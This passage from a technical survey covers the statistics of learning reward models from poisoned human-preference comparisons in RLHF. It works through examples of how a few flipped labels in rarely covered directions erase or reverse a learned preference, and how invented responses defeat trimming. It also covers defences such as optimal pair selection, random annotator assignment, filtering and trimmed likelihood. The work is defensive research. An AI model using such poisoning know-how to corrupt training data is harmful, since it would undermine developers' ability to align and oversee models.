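The same restriction appears in the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which add up to the average squared length of the feature vectors. If no vector is longer than 1, the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1/d. This is why ξ is at most 1/d in Zhang and colleagues' scaling. The difference between two such vectors can have length 2, so the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_diff can reach 4/d, but this limit still shrinks in proportion to 1/d. In the earlier example with six responses, the five relevant eigenvalues add up to 2, so the smallest can be at most 0.4. The developer reaches this value by comparing all 15 pairs equally often.

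In the table, the developer spreads 1,000 labels evenly over d directions. Honest labelers prefer the better response three times out of four in every direction, which gives an estimated reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. The attacker flips ten labels, all in one of these directions.

| Directions | Labels in each | Honest result | Result after ten flips | Estimate after ten flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
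| 2 | 500 | 375 to 125 | 365 to 135 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 75 to 25 | 65 to 35 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 40 | 30 to 10 | 20 to 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 15 to 5 | 5 to 15 | −1.10 |

Coverage is perfectly even in every row, yet the attacker can erase any one preference when there are 25 directions and reverse it when there are 50. If a developer adds a feature to the model and collects data on it without increasing the total number of comparisons, all the older features become easier to attack.

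Even coverage is still the best the developer can do if every direction matters equally. When the data cover all directions, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has a gap proportional to ε/ξ, apart from sampling error. At the best value, ξ = 1/d, the gap is proportional to dε, which matches the lower limit except for factors of H. Suppose d = 10 and ε = 0.01, and set all multipliers to one. Lopsided data with ξ = 0.01 give a bound of 1, which is no guarantee if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even coverage, with ξ = 0.1, reduces the bound to 0.1, and rearranging the data further cannot lower its order.

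At d = 100 the limit reaches 1, so even perfect coverage gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε. Their proof uses a smaller constant, one quarter for a single step, so the proven losses are 0.025 for d = 10 and 0.25 for d = 100. Language-model features have thousands of entries, though far fewer directions may matter in practice.

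Collecting more data with the same mix does not help if ε stays constant, because the contaminated share in the rarest direction is still about ε/ξ. This share reaches one when ε equals ξ, and the guarantee fails beyond that point. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, no guarantee of this kind is possible for more than 100 directions if an attacker controls 1% of the data.

### Choosing which pairs to label

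Real datasets rarely come close to the best coverage, so developers may gain a lot by choosing pairs deliberately. Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose a limited number of measurements. Its usual criteria depend on the matrix Σ_diff, which a developer can compute before anyone labels a pair. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of this matrix, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes it as particularly popular for preference data. G-optimal design minimizes the largest leverage, xᵀΣ_diff⁻¹x, among all available pairs. Zhu and colleagues use leverage as the score for choosing the next comparison.

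A developer might have 1,000 labels, with 960 comparing responses that differ by one unit of accuracy and 40 comparing responses that differ by one unit of courtesy. Honest labels again split three to one. Ten flips on the courtesy pairs turn 30 to 10 into 20 to 20, and the estimated value of courtesy drops from 1.10 to zero. If the developer moves 160 labels from accuracy to courtesy, ten flips turn 150 to 50 into 140 to 60, and the estimate drops by 0.25. Accuracy becomes slightly easier to attack, as the most that ten flips can lower its estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.07. Moving another 300 labels gives an even split, where ten flips lower either estimate by 0.10, so most of the benefit comes from the first 160 labels.

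Leverage predicts these results. A courtesy pair's leverage is one divided by the share of courtesy labels, so it falls from 25 to 5 and then to 2. Multiplying by ε and by 5.3, the log-odds factor for a three-to-one split, gives predicted drops of 1.33, 0.27 and 0.11. The actual drops were 1.10, 0.25 and 0.10. The average leverage in a dataset is d whichever pairs the developer chooses, so the largest leverage cannot be less than d. In a G-optimal design the largest leverage is exactly d, so even the best design leaves damage of order dε.

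Several methods put these criteria into practice. Dope, from *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), extends optimal design to questions in which people rank a list of answers. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proposes ODPO, a method that selects a dataset offline, and proves that the method is optimal in the worst case. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that collects a batch of trajectory pairs and asks people only about the most informative ones, which spares them constant requests.

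Close comparisons are more informative than lopsided ones and harder to poison, but a design based only on Σ_diff ignores how lopsided each comparison is. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticizes earlier designs for using this kind of linear approximation. If the better response wins with probability p, the comparison carries information in proportion to p(1−p), which is 0.25 for an even match but only about 0.05 at p = 0.95. The same factor determines the effect of flipped labels, so flipping a given share of the labels on a pair moves the log-odds about five times as far at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

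Uniform coverage may also be the wrong goal if some directions hardly affect the policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion that takes this into account. They consider a developer who generates many responses per prompt, which is cheap, and can afford to label only some of the pairs. For DPO with honest labels, they prove that the loss in KL-penalized value (reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model) has matching upper and lower bounds proportional to

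(1/n) · tr(I Σ_D⁻¹),

with a pseudo-inverse where Σ_D has no inverse. For log-linear policies, Σ_D is β² times the difference covariance. The matrix I is the Fisher information of the optimal policy, which measures how much its choices change when each weight changes.

In the accuracy and courtesy example, suppose accuracy has 16 times the weight of courtesy in I. Minimizing the criterion then gives accuracy four times as many labels, or 800 against 200. This split is also the best defense against an attacker in the example. The loss in KL-penalized value grows with the square of the error in θ, so ten flips in one direction cause a loss proportional to that direction's weight divided by the square of its share of the labels. At 800 to 200, the relative loss is 25 for either direction. An even split raises it to 64 for accuracy, and the original split of 960 to 40 raises it to 625 for courtesy.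 The same split minimizes the criterion and protects best against the attacker here because each pair differs in only one feature. In general, the best splits for these two goals may differ.

Han and colleagues tested their design with honest labels, so their results measure sampling error, not resistance to poisoning. In a simulation with 12 features and 16 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts, the design's average loss was 4–44% below Dope's at the label budgets they tried. They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, models trained on the selected pairs won more often than models trained on arbitrary pairs.

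Han and colleagues also simulated the common practice of drawing pairs according to how likely the starting model was to produce them. This performed poorly, and with one feature per response it hardly improved as the number of labels grew. Developers who compare only a model's most typical responses therefore collect little data in other directions, which an attacker could exploit.

### Attackers who cannot aim

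A good design protects better if the attacker has to commit before knowing which comparison comes next. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares these cases for a learner who repeatedly chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. If the attacker sees the action before deciding how much to corrupt its reward, the unavoidable loss is of order dC, where C is the total corruption. If the attacker must decide first, the loss falls to order √d · C∞, where C∞ is the sum over rounds of the largest corruption planned for any action. For an attacker who corrupts a share ε of the rounds, the average losses are of order dε and √d · ε. At ε = 0.01 and d = 100, these are 1 and 0.1.

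The square root comes from the leverage of a G-optimal design. If the learner fits the rewards by least squares, changing one reward by at most 1 moves the estimated value of action a by at most |aᵀG⁻¹b|/n, where b is the action that earned the reward and G is the covariance matrix of the design. An attacker who sees b can wait for the most damaging actions, for which |aᵀG⁻¹b| can be as large as d. An attacker who commits before seeing b is limited to the average of |aᵀG⁻¹b| over the design, which is at most √(aᵀG⁻¹a) and therefore at most √d.

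The learner has to draw actions at random to gain this advantage. Liu and colleagues prove that any deterministic learner can lose dC∞, because the attacker can predict its choices. So a fixed schedule is not enough, even if it gives each pair the right number of labels.

Their results concern numerical rewards, but they suggest a precaution for comparisons, which is to assign pairs to annotators at random. Dishonest annotators still see each pair before labeling it, but they cannot choose which pairs they see. In the dataset with 40 courtesy pairs out of 1,000, an attacker who can choose any ten labels to corrupt will choose ten courtesy pairs, while an annotator who receives ten pairs at random gets 0.4 of a courtesy pair on average. This makes the attack resemble uniform-rate corruption. Random assignment does not help if annotators can pick their own tasks from a queue, or if the attacker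 can edit the finished dataset.

### Collecting comparisons as training proceeds

Zhang and colleagues' lower limit applies to a learner that fixes the data distribution in advance. An online learner can instead collect more data on any action that looks suspicious. As of their 2021 paper, the best known lower limit for online learning was Hε, without the factor d.

Later work also found the factor d in online learning, but for regret, the total reward a learner gives up over T rounds, including while it is still learning. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) let the learner choose both responses in every comparison. Their attacker sees the pair and the honest label and can flip up to C labels in total. They prove that some problems force any learner into regret of order (d√T + dC)/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of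 the function that converts reward differences into winning chances. If C = εT, the poisoning part is dε/κ per round. The proof uses a straight line for this function instead of the sigmoid. A lower bound on regret also doesn't show that the final policy must be bad, because a learner can lose reward through exploration and still end up with a good policy.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for multi-step problems where the attacker corrupts the transitions between situations but not the rewards. In these problems, regret is at least (H−2)(d−1)C/64, where C measures how far the attacker distorts the transition probabilities.

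Di and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches their limit up to logarithmic factors. It tends to pick pairs in poorly covered directions, as an optimal design would. To limit the influence of any single answer when fitting the reward, it reduces the weight of comparisons whose leverage exceeds a threshold, in inverse proportion to the square root of that leverage. For the sigmoid, a refined version removes κ from the main sampling term but not from the poisoning term, because the attacker can save flips for lopsided comparisons, where the slope is smallest.

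Weng and colleagues obtain a bound without an explicit factor of d, but against an attacker who cannot aim. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy produces one response and the reference policy another, and a person compares them. The algorithm then refits the policy with a squared loss and an extra term that pushes it away from responses the reference policy has already given. With no privacy noise, the loss in KL-penalized value is at most of order

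κ_cov · (√(ln(|Π|T/δ)/T) + ε), with κ_cov = (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · ln T · √C_cov.

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the allowed chance of failure, R_max bounds the true rewards, and V_max bounds the rewards that a candidate policy implies. The coverability coefficient C_cov replaces the average density ratio C_avg in the offline bound. For a single prompt, C_cov is no larger than either the number of possible responses or the number of candidate policies. With d possible responses, the poisoning term therefore grows like √d · ε, the same dependence that Liu and colleagues found for attackers who commit first.

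Online collection can therefore remove the penalty for a badly chosen dataset, but the constants in this bound are large. With R_max = V_max = 1, ten possible responses and 10,000 rounds, κ_cov is about 430. At ε = 0.01, the poisoning term is then 4.3, more than the largest possible loss. The theorem allows the bad source to adapt to earlier rounds, but each label still comes from it with the same probability ε.

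Timing also matters, because ε is an average over all rounds and an attacker may control nearly all of the early ones. In simulations with 20 features, *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) corrupts only the first rounds, so that the rewards fit a reversed version of the true weights. The paper suggests, as an intuition it did not test separately, that an unprotected learner would pick up the reversed weights faster if the actions were more diverse. This follows from how estimation works, because good coverage helps the learner fit the false answer when most of the labels in a batch are false.

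### When more diversity brings more attackers

All of these calculations keep ε fixed while the comparisons change. This is reasonable when the same people label a better selection of pairs, but less so when covering a new direction requires new people, such as speakers of another language or medical specialists, whom the developer may be less able to vet.

As a rough rule, the exchange is worthwhile if ε grows by a smaller factor than ξ. For the developer with 960 accuracy labels and 40 courtesy labels, ten flips erase the preference for courtesy. If a new contractor supplies the 160 extra courtesy labels in place of 160 accuracy labels, the honest split on courtesy becomes 150 to 50, and an attacker needs 50 flips to force a tie. At the original rate of 1%, about eight of these come from the old annotators' remaining 840 labels, so the other 42 must come from the contractor's 160. The developer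 is better off unless attackers flip more than about 26% of the contractor's labels. At that point, ε has risen from 1% to 5% and ξ from 0.04 to 0.2, both by a factor of five.

That margin is large because the developer started with so few courtesy labels. If the developer already had 400, an even split would raise ξ only from 0.4 to 0.5, and the exchange would become harmful if it raised ε from 1% to more than 1.25%. Using unfamiliar sources to even out a dataset that is already nearly balanced is therefore not worth the risk.

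Pairs that only specialists can judge are a further difficulty, because the developer cannot assign them at random among all annotators. If only one contractor can judge a certain kind of response, the contaminated share in that direction is that contractor's share of false labels, however small ε is for the whole dataset. The developer can avoid this dependence, and check sources against one another, by giving every source some pairs of every kind its annotators can judge.

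Some designs choose annotators as well as comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical literature, treats both choices as parts of one design problem because annotators differ in reliability. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses D-optimal design to make both choices together, with a model of each annotator's expertise. But an attacker who answers ordinary questions well and lies only about a few chosen pairs could earn a high expertise rating and receive more of the informative comparisons, where a false label does the most damage.

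## What can be estimated from poisoned data, and what can be estimated quickly

Some labels in the finished dataset may be false whichever pairs and annotators a developer chooses, so an estimator has to work with them. Two rates describe how accurate it can be. The information-theoretic rate is the smallest error, as a function of the poisoned fraction ε, that any estimator can guarantee, however long it takes to run. The efficient rate is the smallest error that a known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. There are about 10²³ ways to discard ten comparisons out of 1,000, so the guarantee of an estimator that has to try them all has little practical value.

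### The mean of a poisoned sample

The simplest case is estimating the mean of honest data after an attacker has replaced a fraction ε of the sample. This matters for preference learning because training follows an average of gradients, one from each comparison.

The best possible error depends on how often honest data take extreme values. Suppose the attacker can change a fraction ε = 0.01 of the data, and we know only that the honest variance is at most 1. The honest values might all be 0, or they might be 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. If the sample has no more tens than expected, the attacker can turn them all into zeros, making the two cases look the same, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. In general, the attacker can hide a value of 1/√ε that occurs with probability ε, so the error is of order √ε.

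Gaussian data almost never take such values. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can make two Gaussians with variance 1 indistinguishable only if their means differ by at most a few hundredths, and the unavoidable error is of order ε. For sub-Gaussian data, whose extreme values are at most about as common as a Gaussian's, the error is slightly larger, of order ε√ln(1/ε), which is 0.021 when ε = 0.01.

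Diakonikolas and Kane explain that these rates hold in any number of dimensions, but the obvious estimators do not reach them. In one dimension, the median has an error of order ε. Taking the median of each of d features separately can give a combined error of order ε√d, which is 1 for 10,000 features at ε = 0.01. The Tukey median avoids this by using the medians in all directions, but computing it is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method for it exists. Another estimator with error of order ε checks a finite set of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

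### Filtering

Removing the points farthest from the center doesn't solve the problem either. A typical point from a Gaussian with 100 features, each with variance 1, lies at a distance of about 10 from the mean. An attacker can put false points at the same distance, so no single one looks unusual. The false points have to lie in roughly the same direction to move the mean very far, however, and this raises the variance in that direction. Filtering uses this fact:

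1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current data.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove points that lie unusually far out in that direction and go back to step 1.

Suppose the sample has 10,000 points with 100 features, and the attacker replaces 100 points with copies of a single point at distance 10 from the true mean. The sample mean moves by 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. The variance in the attacker's direction rises from 1 to about 1.98, whereas chance alone would raise the largest variance in any direction to about 1.2. Along the attacker's direction, the false points are about 10 from the true mean, and nearly all the honest ones are within 4. A cutoff at 5 removes the attacker's points and almost no honest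 ones.

A more cautious attacker could use a distance of 3. The variance would be only 1.08, which chance could easily produce, so the filter would stop without removing anything. But the mean would move by only 0.03. Diakonikolas and Kane prove a general version of this trade-off. If the honest variance is 1 in every direction and the largest variance in the poisoned sample is 1 + λ, the mean is off by at most a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ), where δ is the error that the honest distribution makes possible anyway. The second term is 0.099 for the first attack and 0.028 for the second, close to the actual shifts.

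The filter works even if it misses some false points and removes some honest ones. In the basic version for Gaussian data, fewer than a third of the points removed in each round are honest. A randomized version removes each point with a probability that increases with its squared distance along the suspicious direction. On real datasets, it typically finishes in a few rounds.

### When the honest variance is unknown

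Step 3 requires some knowledge of the honest variance. If the developer knows the covariance matrix, they can rescale the features so that the honest variance is 1 in every direction, which is called whitening. If they know only that the honest variance is at most 1, the variance can look normal even in a direction the attacker has corrupted. Suppose the honest points do not vary at all in some direction, and the attacker again places 1% of the sample at distance 10. The variance in that direction is then 0.99, which is within the limit, but the mean has moved by 0.1, or √ε.

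The fourth moment would reveal this attack, because the average fourth power along that direction is about 100, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of variance 1. But finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is much harder than finding the one with the largest variance, and researchers believe that no polynomial-time method can do it for arbitrary data.

Sum-of-squares methods use a certificate instead of searching through directions. Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². An algorithm can look for a certificate of this kind to prove that the honest data's moments are small in every direction at once. In *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024), Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues proved that every sub-Gaussian distribution has these certificates. Many specialists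 had expected some to lack them.

For sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance, the result lowers the efficient rate from √ε to ε^(1−1/m), where m is an even number the developer chooses. A larger m brings the rate closer to ε but requires higher-order moments. The number of samples needed grows polynomially in d^m, which is already 100 million with 100 features and m = 4.

The table gives the rates for estimating a mean under strong contamination, with constants omitted.

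| Honest data | Any estimator | Polynomial time | Values at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | √ε | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√ln(1/ε) | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.021 and 0.021 |
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.01 and 0.021 |
| Sub-Gaussian, unknown covariance | ε√ln(1/ε) | ε^(1−1/m) | 0.021 and 0.032 (m = 4) |

### Evidence that some gaps are real

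A gap between two columns may only mean that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Researchers therefore prove lower bounds for broad families of algorithms. One family is statistical-query algorithms, which access the data source only through averages of functions over it. Each average comes with a limited error, and smaller errors correspond to larger samples. In *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) noted that all the recent algorithms for robust estimation in many dimensions fitted this description. A second family consists of tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data.

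For the Gaussian mean, Diakonikolas and Kane report that a statistical-query algorithm would need more than polynomial time to improve on an error of ε√ln(1/ε) under strong contamination. That error is only about twice ε at ε = 0.01, and the gap disappears if the attacker can add points but not remove any. For sub-Gaussian data, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues cite lower bounds suggesting that an efficient method with error ε^(1−1/t) needs a sample size that grows as d raised to a power proportional to t. These bounds apply to statistical-query, low-degree and sum-of-squares methods. They make a fast and accurate method unlikely, but they don't rule out one of a different kind.

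### Regression and coverage

In linear regression, each example has a feature vector x and a numerical response y = ⟨θ,x⟩ + noise, where θ is the weight vector and the noise has standard deviation σ. If the features have mean zero and identity covariance, the product yx has mean θ, so a filter for means can estimate θ. The error of this estimate grows with the length of θ, because large responses make the products more variable. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart therefore subtract the predicted responses and apply the filter again using the residuals. For Gaussian features with known covariance, the final error is of order σε ln(1/ε), while the unavoidable error is of order σε. The method needs about d/ε² examples.

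If the covariance is unknown, they first estimate it from about d²/ε² further examples. They also prove that a statistical-query algorithm using substantially fewer than d² examples must have an error of at least order √ε · σ in some cases, unless it makes exponentially many queries. With unlimited computing time, an estimator needs only about d/ε² examples for an error of order ε. For 100 features and ε = 0.01, d/ε² is 1 million and d²/ε² is 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

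The extra examples do not need responses, so in preference learning they would be pairs that nobody has judged. A language model can generate such pairs with little effort. A developer who generates all the pairs and can keep the attacker from editing them can compute Σ_diff directly, which avoids the problem of unknown covariance.

For developers who cannot do this, poor coverage makes fast estimation harder. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, study Gaussian features whose covariance has condition number κ, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Their algorithm runs in nearly linear time when κ and ε are constant, uses about d/ε⁴ examples and has a prediction error of order σ√(εκ), provided εκ is below a small constant. Their statistical-query lower bound suggests that efficient methods need roughly d² examples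 to achieve a smaller order of error.

If the largest eigenvalue is 1, κ is 1/ξ. The error is then √(ε/ξ), and ε must be small compared with ξ. For the developer with 960 accuracy pairs and 40 courtesy pairs, κ is 24. At ε = 0.01, √(εκ) is 0.49, compared with 0.1 for an even split. The developer's features are not Gaussian, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

When εκ is large, Adil and colleagues show that low-degree methods may need about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) examples to do much better than guessing that every weight is zero. With 10,000 features, ε = 0.1 and κ = 50, this is 250,000 examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With about d² examples, efficient methods can estimate the covariance and rescale the data, so their error no longer depends on κ. For features that are sub-Gaussian after whitening, the sum-of-squares result also gives a regression error of order ε^(1−2/m)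 that doesn't depend on κ.

Such gaps also occur with weaker attackers. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) studies corruption added to the responses without regard to the features. If a fraction α of the responses is clean, efficient statistical-query methods need at least on the order of 1/α² examples, while on the order of 1/α are enough if computing time is unlimited.

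### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Comparisons have binary labels, so the relevant problem is logistic regression. A natural defense is to ignore the comparisons that fit worst. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyze an old method of this kind, which chooses the weights θ and a set S of comparisons together:

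maximize Σ ln P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), summing over i in S, with S containing (1−ε)n comparisons.

If S is fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression. If θ is fixed, the best S consists of the comparisons with the most probable labels. Each half is easy, but the joint problem is not convex, so a solution that no small change can improve need not be the best one. The usual method alternates between the two halves. It starts with all weights at zero, keeps the (1−ε)n most probable labels, refits the weights, and repeats until the likelihood hardly improves. (The version that Awasthi and colleagues analyze also discards some data at the start.)

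Suppose the reward depends on one feature. In 900 of 1,000 comparisons the responses differ by one unit, and the better one wins 675 times. In the other 100 they differ by five units, and the better one always wins. Maximum likelihood gives a weight of 1.11. If an attacker flips ten of the five-unit comparisons, the weight falls to 0.86. At this weight, each flipped label has a probability of 1.4%, while a label favoring the worse response in a one-unit comparison has a probability of 30%. Dropping the ten least probable labels therefore removes the ten flips, and the weight returns to 1.11.

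Trimming fails against false labels that look plausible. If the attacker instead turns ten of the one-unit losses into wins, the weight rises to 1.17. The least probable labels are now honest losses, and dropping ten of them raises the weight to 1.21. No method based on likelihood can distinguish a false label from an honest one when the two comparisons have the same features and the same result.

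Alternating may not find the best solution, so Awasthi and colleagues analyze approximate stationary points. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the estimate. At an approximate stationary point, moving θ̂ slightly toward θ* would barely raise the likelihood of the comparisons in S. They prove that the method reaches such a point and that every such point is close to θ*.

The second claim follows from comparing two forces on θ̂. The honest comparisons in S pull it toward θ*, and their pull grows with its distance from θ*. The false comparisons in S can pull it away only to a limited extent, because they make up at most a share ε of the data and each has a label at least as probable as those of the honest comparisons left out of S. Otherwise, swapping the two would improve the fit. At a stationary point the pulls nearly balance, so the distance cannot be large.

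For binary labels, the resulting error is of order ε ln(1/ε), or 0.046 at ε = 0.01 with a constant of one. The unavoidable error is of order ε, so an efficient method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error. The result requires about d/ε² comparisons, a bound on the length of θ*, and sub-Gaussian features. It holds under strong contamination of the labels.

When the features have a general covariance Σ, the bound applies to the length of Σ^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ*), which is the typical error in predicted reward differences over the dataset. Coverage still matters because the features must be sub-Gaussian after whitening. In the dataset with 40 courtesy pairs out of 1,000, the whitened courtesy feature equals 5 in those 40 pairs and 0 in the rest. The rarer the courtesy pairs, the larger this value and the constant in the bound.

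### When the attacker can rewrite responses

The argument about stationary points also assumes that no small group of comparisons has extreme features. An attacker who can change the features can break this assumption by inventing pairs whose labels fit a false reward well. Trimming might then keep the invented pairs and discard honest ones.

Awasthi and colleagues recover the same error rates by whitening and filtering the features before trimming. But they need to know the honest covariance, which was unnecessary when the attacker could change only labels. Mandal and colleagues use the same combination inside RLHF, but they robustly estimate the difference covariance instead of assuming it is known. Developers could protect themselves from this stronger attack by keeping trusted copies of the responses and recomputing the features from them, so that only the labels could still be poisoned.

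### Parameter error and prediction error

An estimator can have inaccurate weights and still predict well on the data it has seen. If hardly any pairs test courtesy, a large error in its weight adds little to the average prediction error. Zhang and colleagues build their reinforcement-learning algorithms on a robust regression method with two separate guarantees. If γ is the size of the noise and N is large enough to ignore sampling error, they are, up to constants:

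- With uniform coverage ξ, the parameter error ‖ŵ − w*‖ is at most γε/ξ.
- Without any coverage condition, the mean squared prediction error E[⟨x, ŵ − w*⟩²] is at most γ²ε.

The square root comes from the second guarantee, because a mean squared error of ε corresponds to a typical error of √ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, predictions are typically off by 0.1.

If coverage is available, the second guarantee also limits the parameter error. A direction with second moment ξ contributes ξ times the squared error along it, so the error in that direction is at most √(ε/ξ). With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.32 at ξ = 0.1, 0.5 at ξ = 0.04 and 1 at ξ = 0.01, while the first guarantee gives 0.1, 0.25 and 1. The first guarantee is better whenever ε is smaller than ξ. Without a lower limit on ξ, only the second guarantee remains, and any algorithm that relies on it starts from an error of √ε.

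### Regression without assumptions about the features

A better estimator can't remove this square root in general. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which a share 1−ε of the feature values are 0, the rest are 1, and the true weight is either R or −R. An attacker who chooses which responses to corrupt can corrupt every informative one, as with the courtesy pairs in the ten-comparison example. The learner then cannot know the sign of the weight, so the mean squared prediction error is at least of order εR².

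The example also shows a problem with the second guarantee in Zhang and colleagues' assumption, which depends on the noise γ but not on the range R. With no noise, the guarantee implies a perfect fit even on data from which the sign of the weight can't be learned. It is plausible only if the noise is comparable to the range or the features satisfy further conditions. Zhang and colleagues apply it with a noise bound at least as large as the range of the values they predict, so this example doesn't undermine their use of it.

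The result changes if responses are corrupted at random. Chen and colleagues allow any feature vectors of bounded length and assume that responses are corrupted at a uniform rate. Their polynomial-time method has a typical prediction error of order εσ√ln(1/ε), plus terms that vanish as the dataset grows. With ε = 0.01 and σ = R = 1, this is 0.021, compared with 0.1 when an attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. If the attacker can also change the features of randomly selected examples, they can turn zeros into ones and attach false responses, which brings back the squared error of order εR².

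Their method alternates between least squares and reweighting the examples, subject to a constraint on eigenvalues. They show that minimizing a convex loss cannot match it in general, because the squared error can be at least of order ε³Rσ. That exceeds the optimal ε²σ² only if R is larger than σ/ε, which is 100σ at ε = 0.01. Comparison labels are 0 or 1, so their noise is usually not that small relative to their range, and this result gives little reason to abandon the logistic loss.

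Chen and colleagues extend the method to learners who receive examples one at a time and choose among K actions. Poisoning causes a loss per round of order σε√(K ln(1/ε)). Apart from the logarithm, this dependence on √K resembles the dependence on √d in the √d · ε that Liu and colleagues found for attackers who must commit before seeing the learner's action.

### When only a few features matter

If only s of the d features affect people's preferences, the error of an estimator that finds them might depend on s instead of d. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with numerical rewards, including cases with fewer examples than features.

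With uniform coverage and many examples, Tran and colleagues' efficient estimator has a parameter error, summed over all features, of order s√ε/ξ. This bound grows with √ε even though the data cover every direction, while the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues assume grows with ε. Tran and colleagues suspect that their bound is "highly suboptimal". They scale each feature to lie between −1 and 1, so ξ can be as large as 1. Even with ξ = 1, ten relevant features (s = 10), ε = 0.01 and a constant factor of one, the bound is 1.

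For data without uniform coverage, Tran and colleagues compare two estimators by their mean squared prediction error. The first searches over sets of features and has an error of order ε, but there are about 10³³ ways to choose ten features from 10,000, and the general problem is NP-hard. The second runs in polynomial time but has an error of order √ε. The typical prediction errors are the square roots of these, of order √ε and ε^(1/4). They do not prove that efficient methods must have this larger error, and a better sparse regression method could replace theirs without changes to the rest of the learning algorithm.

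## Guarantees when every direction is covered

If the data cover every direction of the reward, a small amount of poison can cause only a small error in the weights, and the damage grows almost in proportion to ε instead of √ε. Mandal and colleagues prove this for RLHF from poisoned comparisons to finished policy, against an attacker who can rewrite responses as well as labels. Their tasks have H steps with d reward weights for each step, so θ and the feature vector of a trajectory each have Hd entries.

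### A poison-resistant RLHF pipeline

Their Algorithm 1 takes the poisoned dataset and a value for ε, and has five stages:

1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to make a robust estimate, Σ̂, of the difference covariance.
3. Whiten the difference features in the second part by multiplying them by Σ̂^(−1/2), then filter out suspicious ones.
4. Fit θ to the remaining comparisons by trimmed maximum likelihood, which ignores the labels that fit worst.
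5. Use θ to score the trajectories in the third part, and run a corruption-robust offline reinforcement-learning method on them to obtain a policy.

The random split spreads the false comparisons roughly evenly across the three parts. If the developer divided the data in a predictable order, an attacker who controlled 1% of all the data could put all their false comparisons into one part and control 3% of that stage's data.

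Trimming alone can fail against invented responses. Suppose the honest difference features have 100 entries, each with variance 1, and the attacker replaces 1% of the comparisons. In each replacement, the responses differ only in courtesy, by ten units, and the ruder one is labeled as preferred. If θ gives courtesy a weight of −1, the model assigns each of these labels a probability of 99.995%. Trimming at this θ would keep all the false comparisons and discard honest ones.

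After whitening, courtesy normally has a variance of 1. The replacements raise it to about 2, so the filter can detect them. After filtering, no small group of comparisons can have a large total second moment, which limits how much the remaining false ones can influence θ.

### The guarantee

Let L be a bound on the length of a trajectory's feature vector, and suppose the robust method in the last stage loses at most f(ε) when the reward is known. The theorem requires Σ_diff ≽ ξL·I with ξ ≥ 5ε, and a number of comparisons n of at least order H^(3/2)(d + ln(1/δ))/ε². With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap is then at most

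f(ε) + 2√(Hd) · C · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √ln(1/(2δε))),

where C is an unspecified constant. For linear Markov decision processes, Mandal and colleagues use the robust method of Zhang and colleagues in the last stage. With enough data and a second coverage condition, f(ε) is of order H³ε/ξ. They summarize the total as order

((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ) · ε^(1−o(1)).

The condition ξ ≥ 5ε limits the number of features, d. In a one-step problem with difference features no longer than 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, so if an attacker controls 1% of the data, the theorem covers at most 20 features. With 20 features and δ = 0.05, it requires about 230,000 comparisons if its constant is one.

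### From a gradient error to a weight error

The proof compares two effects on the fitted weights, as in the analysis of trimmed likelihood by Awasthi and colleagues. At the true weights θ*, the gradients of the honest comparisons average to zero, apart from sampling error. The attacker adds false gradients, and the attack and the trimming together remove up to a fraction 2ε of the honest ones. This leaves a small but nonzero average gradient at θ*, which pushes the fit away from θ*.

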